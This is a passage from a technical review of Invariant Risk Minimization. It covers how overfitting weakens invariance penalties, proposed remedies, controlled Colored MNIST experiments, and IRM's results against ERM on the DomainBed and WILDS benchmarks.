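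The theorem also covers only methods that fit every training example, so it applies to IRMv1 only if IRMv1 interpolates. Wald and colleagues give a reason to expect this in an appendix. They consider data that a linear classifier can fit perfectly, and add a small penalty on the size of the weights to the IRMv1 objective with logistic loss. As this added penalty goes to zero, the direction of the solution can converge only to a maximum-margin classifier. ERM with logistic loss has the same tendency. The result concerns exact minima, and gradient descent might end somewhere else because the IRMv1 objective is non-convex.

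### The simulation

Wald and colleagues tested this with 800 examples at $\theta=1$ and 100 at $\theta=0$, setting $r_c=1$ and $r_s=2$. The ratio $r_s^2/r_c^2$ is 4, above the rough threshold of 2.5 in the table but far below the 80 that the proof requires. As they increased the dimension, they adjusted the noise so that a classifier could interpolate and still predict well on data like the training data. For each dimension they trained linear models by ERM, IRMv1 and four other methods that encourage invariance or protect the worst-off group, with 15 random seeds.

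In low dimensions, the models did not fit all the training data, and the invariance methods had clearly higher robust accuracy than ERM. Above roughly 100 dimensions, the models began to interpolate and this advantage shrank. In the highest dimensions, every method except the two-stage algorithm fitted the training data perfectly and did about as badly as ERM. IRMv1 performed almost identically to ERM.

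The IRMv1 classifier also pointed in almost the same direction as the largest-margin classifier, as the appendix predicts. Two of the other methods, which match the distribution of features across environments, did not maximise the margin but still failed because they fitted every example.

This simulation is the most direct evidence that overfitting can remove IRM's advantage. IRMv1 went from beating ERM to matching it as the dimension grew, while the number of environments, the number of examples and the ratio between the signals stayed the same. Wald and colleagues acknowledge that the eight-to-one imbalance favours this outcome.

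### The Waterbirds test

Wald and colleagues then passed the 4,795 training images of the Waterbirds dataset through a ResNet-18, a standard pretrained image network, which they kept fixed. A random transformation converted the network's 512 features into between 50 and 2,500 new ones, and a logistic regression used these to predict the type of bird. Varying the number of new features changed the size of the model without changing the images.

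This experiment used MinDiff rather than IRMv1. MinDiff is a fairness penalty that pushes a model towards similar false negative rates in two groups, which here were images with water and land backgrounds. A false negative was a waterbird classified as a landbird. The experiment therefore tests the broader claim that interpolation disables penalties of this kind.

With fewer than about 1,000 features, the model did not fit all the training data, and the penalty reduced the gap in false negative rates. With 1,000 or more, it fitted all the data, and the penalty had no useful effect. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20% in relative terms, whatever the number of features. Wald and colleagues repeated each run 25 times.

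### Enforcing invariance in a second stage

The two-stage algorithm allows overfitting at first and imposes invariance only on a very small model. It splits the data from each environment in half. From the first half, it computes a separate classifier $w_e$ for each environment, the average of $y_i x_i$. Apart from noise, these classifiers are

$$w_1 \approx \mu_c + \theta_1\mu_s, \qquad w_2 \approx \mu_c + \theta_2\mu_s$$

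The second stage combines $w_1$ and $w_2$ as $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. It uses the held-out half to choose $v_1$ and $v_2$, requiring the average output on positive examples to be the same in both environments. With enough data, this means $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$, which cancels the spurious signal. The second stage cannot memorise the held-out examples because it chooses only two numbers.

If $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, for example, the algorithm sets $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$, which leaves $0.5\,\mu_c$. If $\theta_2=0.9$, it sets $v_1=-0.9$ and leaves only $0.1\,\mu_c$, while the noise from the two classifiers is slightly larger. If the environments are equally large, the first stage would then need about 36 times as many examples to reach the same error rate. The method therefore works best when the environments differ a lot. If $\theta_2=0$, it discards the first environment's classifier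 and uses only the second's, so its accuracy can depend heavily on how much data the smaller environment has.

In the simulation, where the second stage used the V-REx penalty instead of the constraint on positive examples, the algorithm kept its robust accuracy as the dimension grew. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues used all the training data in both stages, so the benefit there came from the small second-stage model and not from held-out data. The subspace methods described earlier also reduce the dimension before fitting a classifier, but their guarantees assume unlimited data.

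### Averaging over classifiers

Lin and colleagues kept a single training objective but changed how it measures invariance. With little data, the best-fitting classifier in each environment is a poor guide to whether the environments differ. Suppose one value of a feature occurs with three positive labels out of three in one hospital and two out of three in another. The best-fitting probabilities are 1.00 and 0.67. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimates are 0.80 and 0.60, and both remain uncertain, so the hospitals look less different. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, the Bayesian estimates would be almost 1.00 and 0.67.

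Bayesian IRM applies this idea to the final classifier. Given a representation, it estimates a distribution $q^e$ over classifiers from each environment's data and a shared distribution $q$ from the pooled data. Its penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_e\left(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q^e}\left[\ln p(D^e\mid w)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\ln p(D^e\mid w)\right]\right)$$

where $D^e$ is the data from environment $e$ after the representation has transformed it. The penalty is large when classifiers fitted to one environment explain its data much better than shared classifiers do. Lin and colleagues proved that it goes to zero with increasing data if the representation contains no spurious features. Training alternates between updating these distributions, which the method approximates as Gaussian, and updating the representation.

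The expectations are estimated by random sampling. Near the end of training the true penalty is close to zero, but the variance of its estimate from $K$ samples stays near a constant divided by $K$, so the noise can be much larger than the penalty. Lin and colleagues therefore used the same random draws for both distributions, so that most of the noise cancels in the subtraction.

"Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization" reports that its method consistently outperformed earlier versions of IRM on four datasets. However, the Bayesian penalty is still close to zero if the representation has memorised the training labels, because the transformed data then look the same in every environment and the distributions over classifiers agree. Any benefit must come from how the penalty guides training before the representation memorises the labels.

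### Limiting the number of features

Another remedy is to prevent memorisation by restricting the model. Large networks are easier to train, but the analysis and experiments in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) indicate that overfitting harms IRM much more easily than it harms ERM. The paper's method therefore keeps the large network but requires it to be sparse, so that it can use only a small part of its capacity.

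Sparsity strongly limits how much a classifier can memorise. There are about $10^{271}$ ways to assign two labels to 900 examples, and a linear classifier with 1,000 features in general position can produce all of them. If it may use only ten features, but can choose any ten, it can produce fewer than $10^{45}$. This sparse classifier could still fit labels that depend on a few features, but it would have essentially no chance of fitting 900 random labels.

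Sparsity helps because the invariance penalty stays informative when the model cannot fit all the training data, but a tight limit on the number of features may favour the wrong ones. If the invariant signal is spread over fifty features and the spurious signal is in one, a model restricted to ten features can capture all of the spurious signal but only part of the invariant one. The penalty then has to exclude the spurious feature, which it can do only if that feature's relationship with the label differs between training environments.

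In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025), Du and Banerjee present what they call the first correct non-asymptotic (finite-sample) analysis of the original sparse formulation of IRM. They also point out that most versions of IRM have no explicit way of selecting features.

### Extrapolated penalties and pretrained models

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, also from 2025, tries to strengthen the penalty itself. IRMv1 averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it, so positive and negative gradients can cancel. The new method squares the gradient of each example before averaging:

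$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X^e),Y^e)\right)^2\right]$$

$J$ is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty, and its value for a mixture of two environments is the corresponding weighted average of their $J$ values. The method can therefore use weights that add up to 1 but include negative ones, which imitates environments more extreme than any in the training data. It penalises the worst case among these combinations. A second version penalises the variance of $J_e$ across environments.

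The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows why the extrapolation is necessary. The digit-only predictor has $J=0.188$ in both training environments, because label noise produces large gradients on individual examples. The ERM predictor has 0.099 and 0.180, so the penalty would favour ERM without extrapolation. If the weights are allowed to reach −1, the worst case stays at 0.188 for the digit-only predictor but rises to 0.261 for ERM. Extrapolation helps less in the version with 10% label noise, where scalar IRM follows colour. The colour-following predictor has $J$ values of 0.091 and 0.109, compared with 0.230 for the digit-only predictor, and the weights would have to go below about −6 for the digit-only predictor to have the lower worst case.

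The method outperformed earlier versions of IRM in the paper's experiments, which included large networks on four image datasets. But once a model fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, and so is every combination of the $J_e$. Like the Bayesian penalty, this one can therefore affect the result only before the model has fully memorised the training data.

Pretrained models can still overfit. The Waterbirds test used a fixed, pretrained network, and the fairness penalty still failed once the classifier on top had enough features to fit the training data. In *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study large pretrained models with only a few labelled examples, which makes memorisation even easier. They note that few methods beat ERM on out-of-distribution data even when training data are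 plentiful, and they also use a Bayesian approach.

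## Controlled experiments with a known spurious feature

When researchers build the spurious feature into a dataset, they know which predictor IRM should find and how accurate it can be. In the original Colored MNIST, for example, a network can reach 75% test accuracy by relying on the digit but gets about 10% by relying on colour. In later variations of this task, IRM's large advantage depended on the amount of data, how much the environments differed and how the experimenters chose their settings.

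### Four ways to colour the digits

Ahuja and colleagues built one version of Colored MNIST for each kind of shift in their theory, plus a hybrid. Each version has two training environments and a test environment where the misleading relation between color and label reverses.

The anti-causal version is the original task, in which colour follows the noisy label. In the confounded version, colour depends on the label noise instead. In training, an image is usually green if the experimenters flipped its label and red if they did not. This rule fails for 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test. Colour alone barely helps predict the label, because about half the images of each colour have label 1. But a network can combine colour with the digit's shape, predicting the label that the shape indicates on red images and the opposite label on green ones. Its error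 rates are then the same 10%, 20% and 90%. The hybrid version uses the anti-causal rule with probability 0.8 and the confounded rule otherwise.

The covariate-shift version has no label noise. Each image gets a random colour, and the experimenters then discard some images. If an image's colour matches its label, they keep it with probability 0.9 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other and 0.1 at test. For a mismatched image, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Colour is therefore strongly correlated with the label in training, but it gives no extra information about the label to a network that can recognise the digits.

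The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified, averaged over ten trials. The first number in each cell is for ERM and the second is for IRM.

| Training examples | Covariate shift | Confounded | Anti-causal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.4 / 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 62.9 / 61.1 |
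| 10,000 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 62.1 / 51.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 60.5 / 35.0 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 59.7 / 32.8 |
| Perfect digit reading | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

On the anti-causal task, IRM is no better than ERM with 1,000 or 5,000 examples. With 60,000, IRM's error is within eight points of the best possible, while ERM's has hardly improved. The other two tasks on which theory favours IRM follow the same pattern. IRM therefore needs more than 5,000 images to beat ERM here, even on a task that suits it and has only two classes and one spurious feature.

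IRM does worst on the confounded task, where its final error of 44.9% is only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations due to confounding are harder to remove and may need more samples, but increasing the data from 30,000 to 60,000 samples lowered the error by only two percentage points. The task's design may also contribute to the error, since a network has to read the digit before it can exploit the colour, which could make the two hard to separate. Confounding in other datasets need not work this way.

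Under covariate shift, neither method consistently beats the other. IRM is 4.4 points better at 1,000 examples, and ERM is 1.5 points better at 60,000. The theoretical result for this case assumes plenty of data. With few images, both methods rely partly on colour, and errors at 1,000 examples are high.

### Why IRM needed so much data

Memorisation is a likely reason for IRM's failure at small sample sizes. Ahuja and colleagues trained IRM for 1,000 steps with batches of 512 images, which is about 500 passes through a dataset of 1,000 images but fewer than nine through one of 60,000. A network with 390 units in each hidden layer can probably memorise 1,000 images in that time, after which the penalty has almost no effect. Noise in the estimated penalty could also contribute, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

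The experimenters chose IRM's penalty weight by performance on held-out data from the training environments, which favours networks that use colour. But the smallest weight they tried was 10,000, so they could not select anything close to ERM. In the later information-bottleneck experiments, IRM scored below 20% accuracy on the same dataset when tuned on the training environments, perhaps because the range of weights was different.

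The same group's ten-input regressions showed a different pattern. Under confounding, IRM had a large advantage over ERM at 50 examples, but this had disappeared by 500, when IRM's squared distance from the correct weights was 0.15 and ERM's was 0.14. Under anti-causal dependence, IRM's squared distance remained 0.20 to 0.27 lower than ERM's from 200 examples onwards.

A linear model with ten coefficients cannot memorise 50 noisy examples, so these regressions avoid the memorisation that probably affected the image networks. But they use low penalty weights, which makes them weaker evidence about the penalty.

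### Random settings and model selection

The settings in the original comparison favoured IRM. To correct for this, Kamath and colleagues trained networks with ERM and with IRMv1 100 times, each time with a new random split of the data and settings drawn at random from the same ranges as the original experiment. The hidden layers had between 64 and 511 units, and the penalty weight rose from 1 to a value between 100 and 1,000,000 after 50 to 250 steps. The loss was the squared error.

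On the original task, IRMv1 clearly had the lower test loss across these runs, although it did not quite match the best invariant predictor. So its advantage there does not depend on a lucky choice of settings.

In practice, however, someone has to choose a single network without seeing the test environment. Kamath and colleagues tried the obvious rule of taking the run with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments, with the penalty weight fixed at 1,000,000. The network they selected this way had a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero. Most IRMv1 runs were better than ERM, but selecting by the training objective did not find a good one. Memorisation may again be part of the reason, because it also lowers that objective.

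They also ran the version with 10% label noise, where exact scalar IRM follows colour more than ERM does. In these runs, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss, and the network selected for each did about as well as always predicting zero, which has a loss of 0.5. The digit-only predictor would have had a loss of 0.18.

Unlike the model in the two-bit theory, these networks receive digit and colour mixed in the same pixels. Kamath and colleagues therefore tried a network with separate branches for the grey image and the colour. They also made colour the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one. IRMv1's disadvantage relative to ERM was clearest when they combined these two changes, and it was generally less visible with logistic loss. The theoretical failure is therefore real, but an ordinary network may not find the exact solution that produces it.

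IRM's success can also look less impressive when measured by loss rather than accuracy. Huh and Baidya reported the following losses on the standard Colored MNIST.

| Method | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| ERM | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1 with a stricter constrained optimiser | 0.62 | 0.69 |

A model that gives both classes a probability of 50% for every image has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 had this loss in both training and test, so its predictions were apparently close to 50%. It avoided ERM's confident mistakes, but a model that ignored the image could do the same. A network with predictions this close to 50% could still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls.

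### How different the environments must be

The standard task has two training environments, with colour error rates of 10% and 20%. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied the gap between the two rates while keeping their average at 20%. They used 50,000 training images, split equally between the environments, and averaged ten runs.

With no gap, no method can identify colour as the unreliable feature. IRMv1 outperformed ERM as soon as the gap was above zero, and outperformed guessing once the gap reached 5 percentage points. As the gap grew further, IRMv1's test accuracy rose towards the 70.6% of a network trained on grey images.

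The two-bit model gives a rough idea of why very small gaps are so difficult. With squared loss and 25% label noise, the squared gradient of the ERM predictor in each environment is about $0.10\,g^2$, where $g$ is the gap. ERM's training loss is about 0.11 lower than that of the digit-only predictor. The digit-only predictor therefore has the better IRMv1 score only if

$$\lambda > \frac{1.1}{g^2}$$

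Halving the gap quadruples the penalty weight needed. But the weight also has an upper limit, above which sampling noise causes the zero predictor to have the lowest penalised loss. With 25,000 images per environment, this limit is about 16,700.

| Gap between colour error rates | Smallest useful $\lambda$ | Largest useful $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 27 | 16,700 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 16,700 |
| 0.05 | 430 | 16,700 |
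| 0.01 | 11,000 | 16,700 |

At a gap of one percentage point, almost no useful weights remain. The networks were trained with a different loss, so the exact values do not apply to them, but the range of useful weights should narrow in a similar way.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can fall dramatically when the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label. One plausible reason is that a strong correlation leaves few exceptions to learn from. If colour mispredicts the label in only 1% of 25,000 images, there are about 250 exceptions, and a large network can memorise them. The environments are also likely to differ less. If colour mispredicts the label at most 2% of the time in every environment, the rates in any two environments can differ by at most two percentage points.

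### When the invariant feature also varies

Real features are rarely exactly invariant. To imitate this, Choe and colleagues let the digit's error rate differ between the two training environments, with an average of 25%, and kept the colour error rates at 10% and 20%.

IRMv1 reached 70.4% test accuracy when the digit's error rates were five points apart, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. As the difference grew further, accuracy fell smoothly. It was close to 50% at ten points, which matched the difference in the colour's error rates, and approached ERM's accuracy beyond that. IRMv1 seemed to rely on whichever feature's error rate varied less, even though colour was the better predictor in training.

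Choe and colleagues suggested that the 50% result may have arisen because the network either ignored both features or gave them equal weight. The two-bit model suggests that either can happen, depending on whether the two features are more reliable in the same environment or in different ones. In an example with squared loss, colour is wrong 20% of the time in the first environment and 10% in the second. If the digit is wrong 20% and then 30% of the time, the best odd predictor that passes the scalar test has a weight of 0.48 on the digit and 0.40 on the colour. If the digit is wrong 30% and then 20% of the time, the weights are −0.08 and 0.07, which is close to ignoring both.

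This experiment is encouraging because IRMv1 still used the digit after a small departure from invariance. But it had only two environments. With three, exact scalar IRM can lose every useful predictor after much smaller departures. The experiment also shows that IRM favours the digit only under some conditions. If two hospitals differ more in how they diagnose a disease than in how they use their scanners, IRM may keep the scanner artefact and discard the symptoms.

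### A misleading punctuation mark

Choe and colleagues applied the same design to text. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They removed the final punctuation, flipped 25% of the labels and then, in the training environments, added a full stop to most sentences labelled positive and an exclamation mark to most labelled negative. The punctuation did not match the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the out-of-distribution test. The model averaged the numerical representations of the words in a sentence.

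| Method | New data from environment 1 | New data from environment 2 | Reversed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2% | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| IRMv1 | 57.7% | 62.1% | 61.4% |
| ERM without the added signals | 58.7% | 65.8% | 61.5% |

IRMv1 did almost exactly as well on the reversed sentences as a model trained without the misleading punctuation, but it lost 13.5 and 19.7 percentage points on new data from the two training environments. ERM is therefore the better choice for someone who expects the punctuation rule to persist. Each test set had only about 290 sentences, so differences of a few points mean little, but a 31-point advantage is far too large to be noise.

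This model was much simpler than a modern language model, and a single added token is an unusually easy feature to isolate. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as part of the evidence that IRM's performance depends on practical details such as dataset size and the strength of the bias.

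### Batch size and network width

Most experiments on Colored MNIST used the original training procedure, which computes each update from all 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues compared this with batches of about 1,000 images for seven versions of IRM. The smaller batches improved every version and raised the average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4%. IRMv0 gained the most, rising from 65.4% to 68.4%.

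The gap between the best and worst of the seven methods shrank from 2.5 points with full batches to 1.1 points with small batches. Some of the progress that later methods reported over IRMv1 may therefore have come from how well each method worked under a poor training procedure.

However, the improvement might come from the smaller batches, the larger number of updates or the retuned settings. Full-batch training ran for 500 passes through the data, with one update per pass. Small-batch training ran for 200 passes with 1,024 images per batch, which gives nearly 10,000 updates. Zhang and colleagues also retuned the settings for small batches but kept the original ones for full batches.

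Nearly all the methods lost accuracy when Zhang and colleagues widened the network beyond its original 390 units per hidden layer. Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and their own BLOC-IRM held up best at 800 units or more. The drop fits the evidence that overfitting weakens the penalty, and it means the usual results on Colored MNIST come from a network whose size happens to suit IRM. Accuracy also fell when the training environments differed in their mix of classes, digits or colours.

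### One test environment or many

The usual test environment, where colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time, can also mislead, because a predictor that has learned to go slightly against colour will do better there than one that ignores it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each network in 19 environments, with colour error rates from 5% to 95%. At 90%, the ensemble method IRM-Game did best, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. At error rates below 40%, the order was reversed. IRMv1 had the best average of the three and varied least between environments.

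They applied the same kind of test to other constructed datasets. Colored Fashion-MNIST replaces the digits with pictures of clothing, and Colored-Object places photographed objects on coloured backgrounds. CIFAR-MNIST combines pictures of birds and planes with the digits 0 and 1. The last dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of faces, and the task was to recognise a smile. They selected the photographs so that hair colour correlated with smiling. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst test environments.

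| Dataset | ERM average | ERM spread | IRMv1 average | IRMv1 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.2% | 90.7 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| Colored Fashion-MNIST | 49.8% | 88.6 | 68.8% | 1.5 |
| Colored-Object | 41.1% | 86.4 | 64.4% | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4% | 85.5 | 61.5% | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 72.4% | 10.7 | 72.5% | 10.2 |

A predictor that used only colour on Colored MNIST would average 50% accuracy, with a spread of 90 points, so ERM behaved almost exactly like one. IRMv1 nearly removed the dependence on colour. But the average gives equal weight to all 19 environments, including those where the correlation reverses. A colour-only predictor is right more than 68.3% of the time in the six environments where colour is wrong in less than 31.7% of cases. If new environments usually resemble the training environments, ERM may still be the better choice.

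### Where the constructed correlation stops helping IRM

For the first four datasets in the table, the designers added a spurious feature that is easy to detect and made it a very good predictor of the label in training. They also made its reliability differ between environments and recorded which environment each image came from. Real data, such as data from five hospitals, might meet none of these conditions, so a 19-point improvement on Colored MNIST is little evidence of how often IRM would help on such data.

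CelebA is closer to a natural problem because hair colour was already part of the photographs, although the experimenters still controlled its correlation with the label. ERM's accuracy varied by only 10.7 points between environments, which suggests that the network relied mainly on the smile and that IRM had little to correct. IRMv1's average was 0.1 points higher than ERM's, well within the variation between runs. BLOC-IRM, the best method Zhang and colleagues tried, beat ERM by only about one point.

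## Comparisons on realistic benchmarks

IRM has usually matched ERM or done worse on datasets where nobody planted a spurious feature. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks released in 2020, DomainBed and WILDS. Researchers in this area call environments "domains" and prediction in new ones "domain generalisation".

### DomainBed

Earlier studies had used different networks and different ways of choosing settings, which made their scores hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed and used it to compare 14 algorithms under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, held out one environment of each dataset for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every environment.

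For each algorithm and test environment, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and picked one of the resulting networks. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in all. For every dataset except the two based on MNIST, they started from a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

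The table gives test accuracy in percent with standard errors, when held-out data from the training environments decide which network to use.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | Training environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour error rate | 2 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 5 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 3 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 |
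| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 3 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 |
| Office-Home | Style of the picture | 3 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 3 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 5 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 |
| Average | | | 66.6 | 65.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. IRM's average was 1.2 points below ERM's, but the gap shrinks to about a quarter of a point without DomainNet. In the DomainNet scores reprinted in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, IRM is behind ERM in all six styles, by 1.3 points on quick drawings and 11.4 on photographs.

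The near-ties are partly due to the experimental design. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of their algorithms have settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, that make them behave like ERM. A search that includes such settings can produce a tie even if the penalty never helps. A clear loss, as on DomainNet, means either the search did not include a harmless setting or the selection rule did not pick it.

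The choice of network mattered more than the choice between ERM and IRM. Replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with the ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five natural datasets by 5.3 points, while ERM's lead over IRM on those datasets was 1.7 points.

### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

A developer has to choose IRM's penalty weight before seeing the test environment, usually by trying several weights and keeping the network with the highest accuracy on held-out data. If those data come from the training environments, this favours networks that use spurious features. In the original Colored MNIST task, a network that uses colour, the spurious feature, is right 85% of the time in the pooled training environments, compared with 75% for one that uses the digit.

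Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared this rule with two others. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each training environment. It then trains a final network on all the training environments, using the settings with the highest average accuracy. Oracle selection chooses settings using held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark a method, and they evaluated each network on this data only once, after training.

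An earlier version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), gives the Colored MNIST results separately for each test environment. Each cell lists ERM's accuracy first and IRM's second.

| Colour error rate at test | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7 / 72.0 | 46.0 / 49.3 | 72.3 / 72.7 |
| 20% | 73.2 / 73.2 | 46.6 / 49.5 | 73.1 / 72.8 |
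| 90% | 10.0 / 10.1 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 30.0 / 65.2 |

The last row is the original task. On it, IRM beats ERM by 35 points with oracle selection but by only 0.1 points with training-environment validation, even though both selection methods were applied to the same 20 training runs. In the first two rows, the training data includes the environment with reversed colours. This makes colour unreliable across the pooled data, so ERM learns to use the digit's shape without an invariance penalty. DomainBed's main results average the three rows, which hides most of the difference that IRM can make.

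Leave-one-domain-out validation fails here because there are only two training environments. Each trial network learns from one, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with. If the two colour error rates are 10% and 20%, a network that relies on colour also does well on the held-out environment, and the rule selects it. If the rates are 20% and 90%, every network that relies on colour does badly on the held-out environment. The rule may then select a network that has learned almost nothing, which would explain the scores near 50%.

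The published scores do not support the view that poor model selection also explains IRM's results on the natural datasets. The table shows IRM's accuracy minus ERM's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | +1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| PACS | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Office-Home | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Terra Incognita | +1.5 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
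| DomainNet | −7.0 | −7.1 | −13.3 |

With oracle selection, which chooses models using data from the test environment, IRM trails ERM on all five benchmarks. This method should have identified any networks in IRM's search that generalised better than ERM's. IRM's two small leads, on VLCS and Terra Incognita, appear under only one of the three selection rules, and neither is large compared with its standard error.

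IRM's accuracy on DomainNet was 33.9% with training-environment validation but only 28.0% with oracle selection. Oracle selection could use only the final version of each network, so IRM's networks probably got worse late in training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that anyone who proposes an algorithm for this problem should also specify how to choose its settings. IRM has no agreed rule for this. One practical option is to reserve an extra environment for validation, but this helps only if the spurious relation changes there roughly as it will at test. If the colour error rate in the extra environment were 25%, for example, colour and digit would look equally reliable.

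### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of their own datasets were realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. *WILDS* (2020) collected ten datasets from applications where the data change in practice. It includes only datasets on which ERM did much worse after the change. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, ERM's accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new hospital.

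The WILDS team tuned the penalty weight on a validation set from environments absent from both the training and test data. For wildlife photographs, these were pictures from a third set of cameras. Tuning this way should suit IRM better than validation on the training environments. The table covers the nine datasets on which the team ran IRM, with standard deviations across runs in parentheses. The measure differs between datasets, but higher is always better.

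| Dataset | Task and change | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species, new cameras | 31.0 (1.3) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images, new hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1 | Images of treated cells, new batches | 29.9 (0.4) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Properties of molecules, new structures | 27.2 (0.3) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.0 (3.6) | 66.3 (2.1) |
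| FMoW | Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellites, new countries | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Amazon | Star ratings, new reviewers | 53.8 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories | 67.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

IRM scored lower than ERM on eight of the nine datasets. The differences on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap are within the variation between runs, but IRM's score was about half of ERM's on iWildCam and just over a quarter of ERM's on RxRx1.

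CivilComments is an apparent exception. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the score is for the demographic group on which the model does worst. IRM beat ERM by 10.3 points, but the WILDS team attributes the gain to another part of their implementation, which showed the model more examples from the minority group. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, had the same advantage and scored 65.6. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, scored 70.0. Testing the invariance penalty itself would require giving ERM the same extra examples.

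### Comparisons since 2021

Many recent papers list IRM as a baseline, but often with old scores. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints DomainBed's IRM scores of 83.5% on PACS and 78.5% on VLCS. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists IRM scores on VLCS that match DomainBed's in every environment. These tables add no independent evidence about IRM.

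The small differences between IRM and ERM are fragile. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, IRM scores 47.6% on Terra Incognita, as before, but ERM scores 47.8% rather than 46.1%, which turns IRM's 1.5-point lead into a 0.2-point deficit. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a new run on a constructed task, Colored MNIST, in which IRM scored below ERM's 27.2% with 5,000 images per training environment.

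According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that networks pretrained on web-scale data have since dramatically improved results on these benchmarks, which makes it unclear whether the training methods themselves are getting better.

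Zhu and colleagues applied linear classifiers to PACS, using features from CLIP and DINOv2, two families of large pretrained image models. Their best average accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 85.5% for ERM in DomainBed. The best classifier also received a description of the picture's style, but for the largest models this gave little or no improvement over ordinary ERM. The experiment compared two forms of ERM and did not test IRM directly. Still, the results suggest that IRM could gain at most a percentage point or two on PACS with such features.

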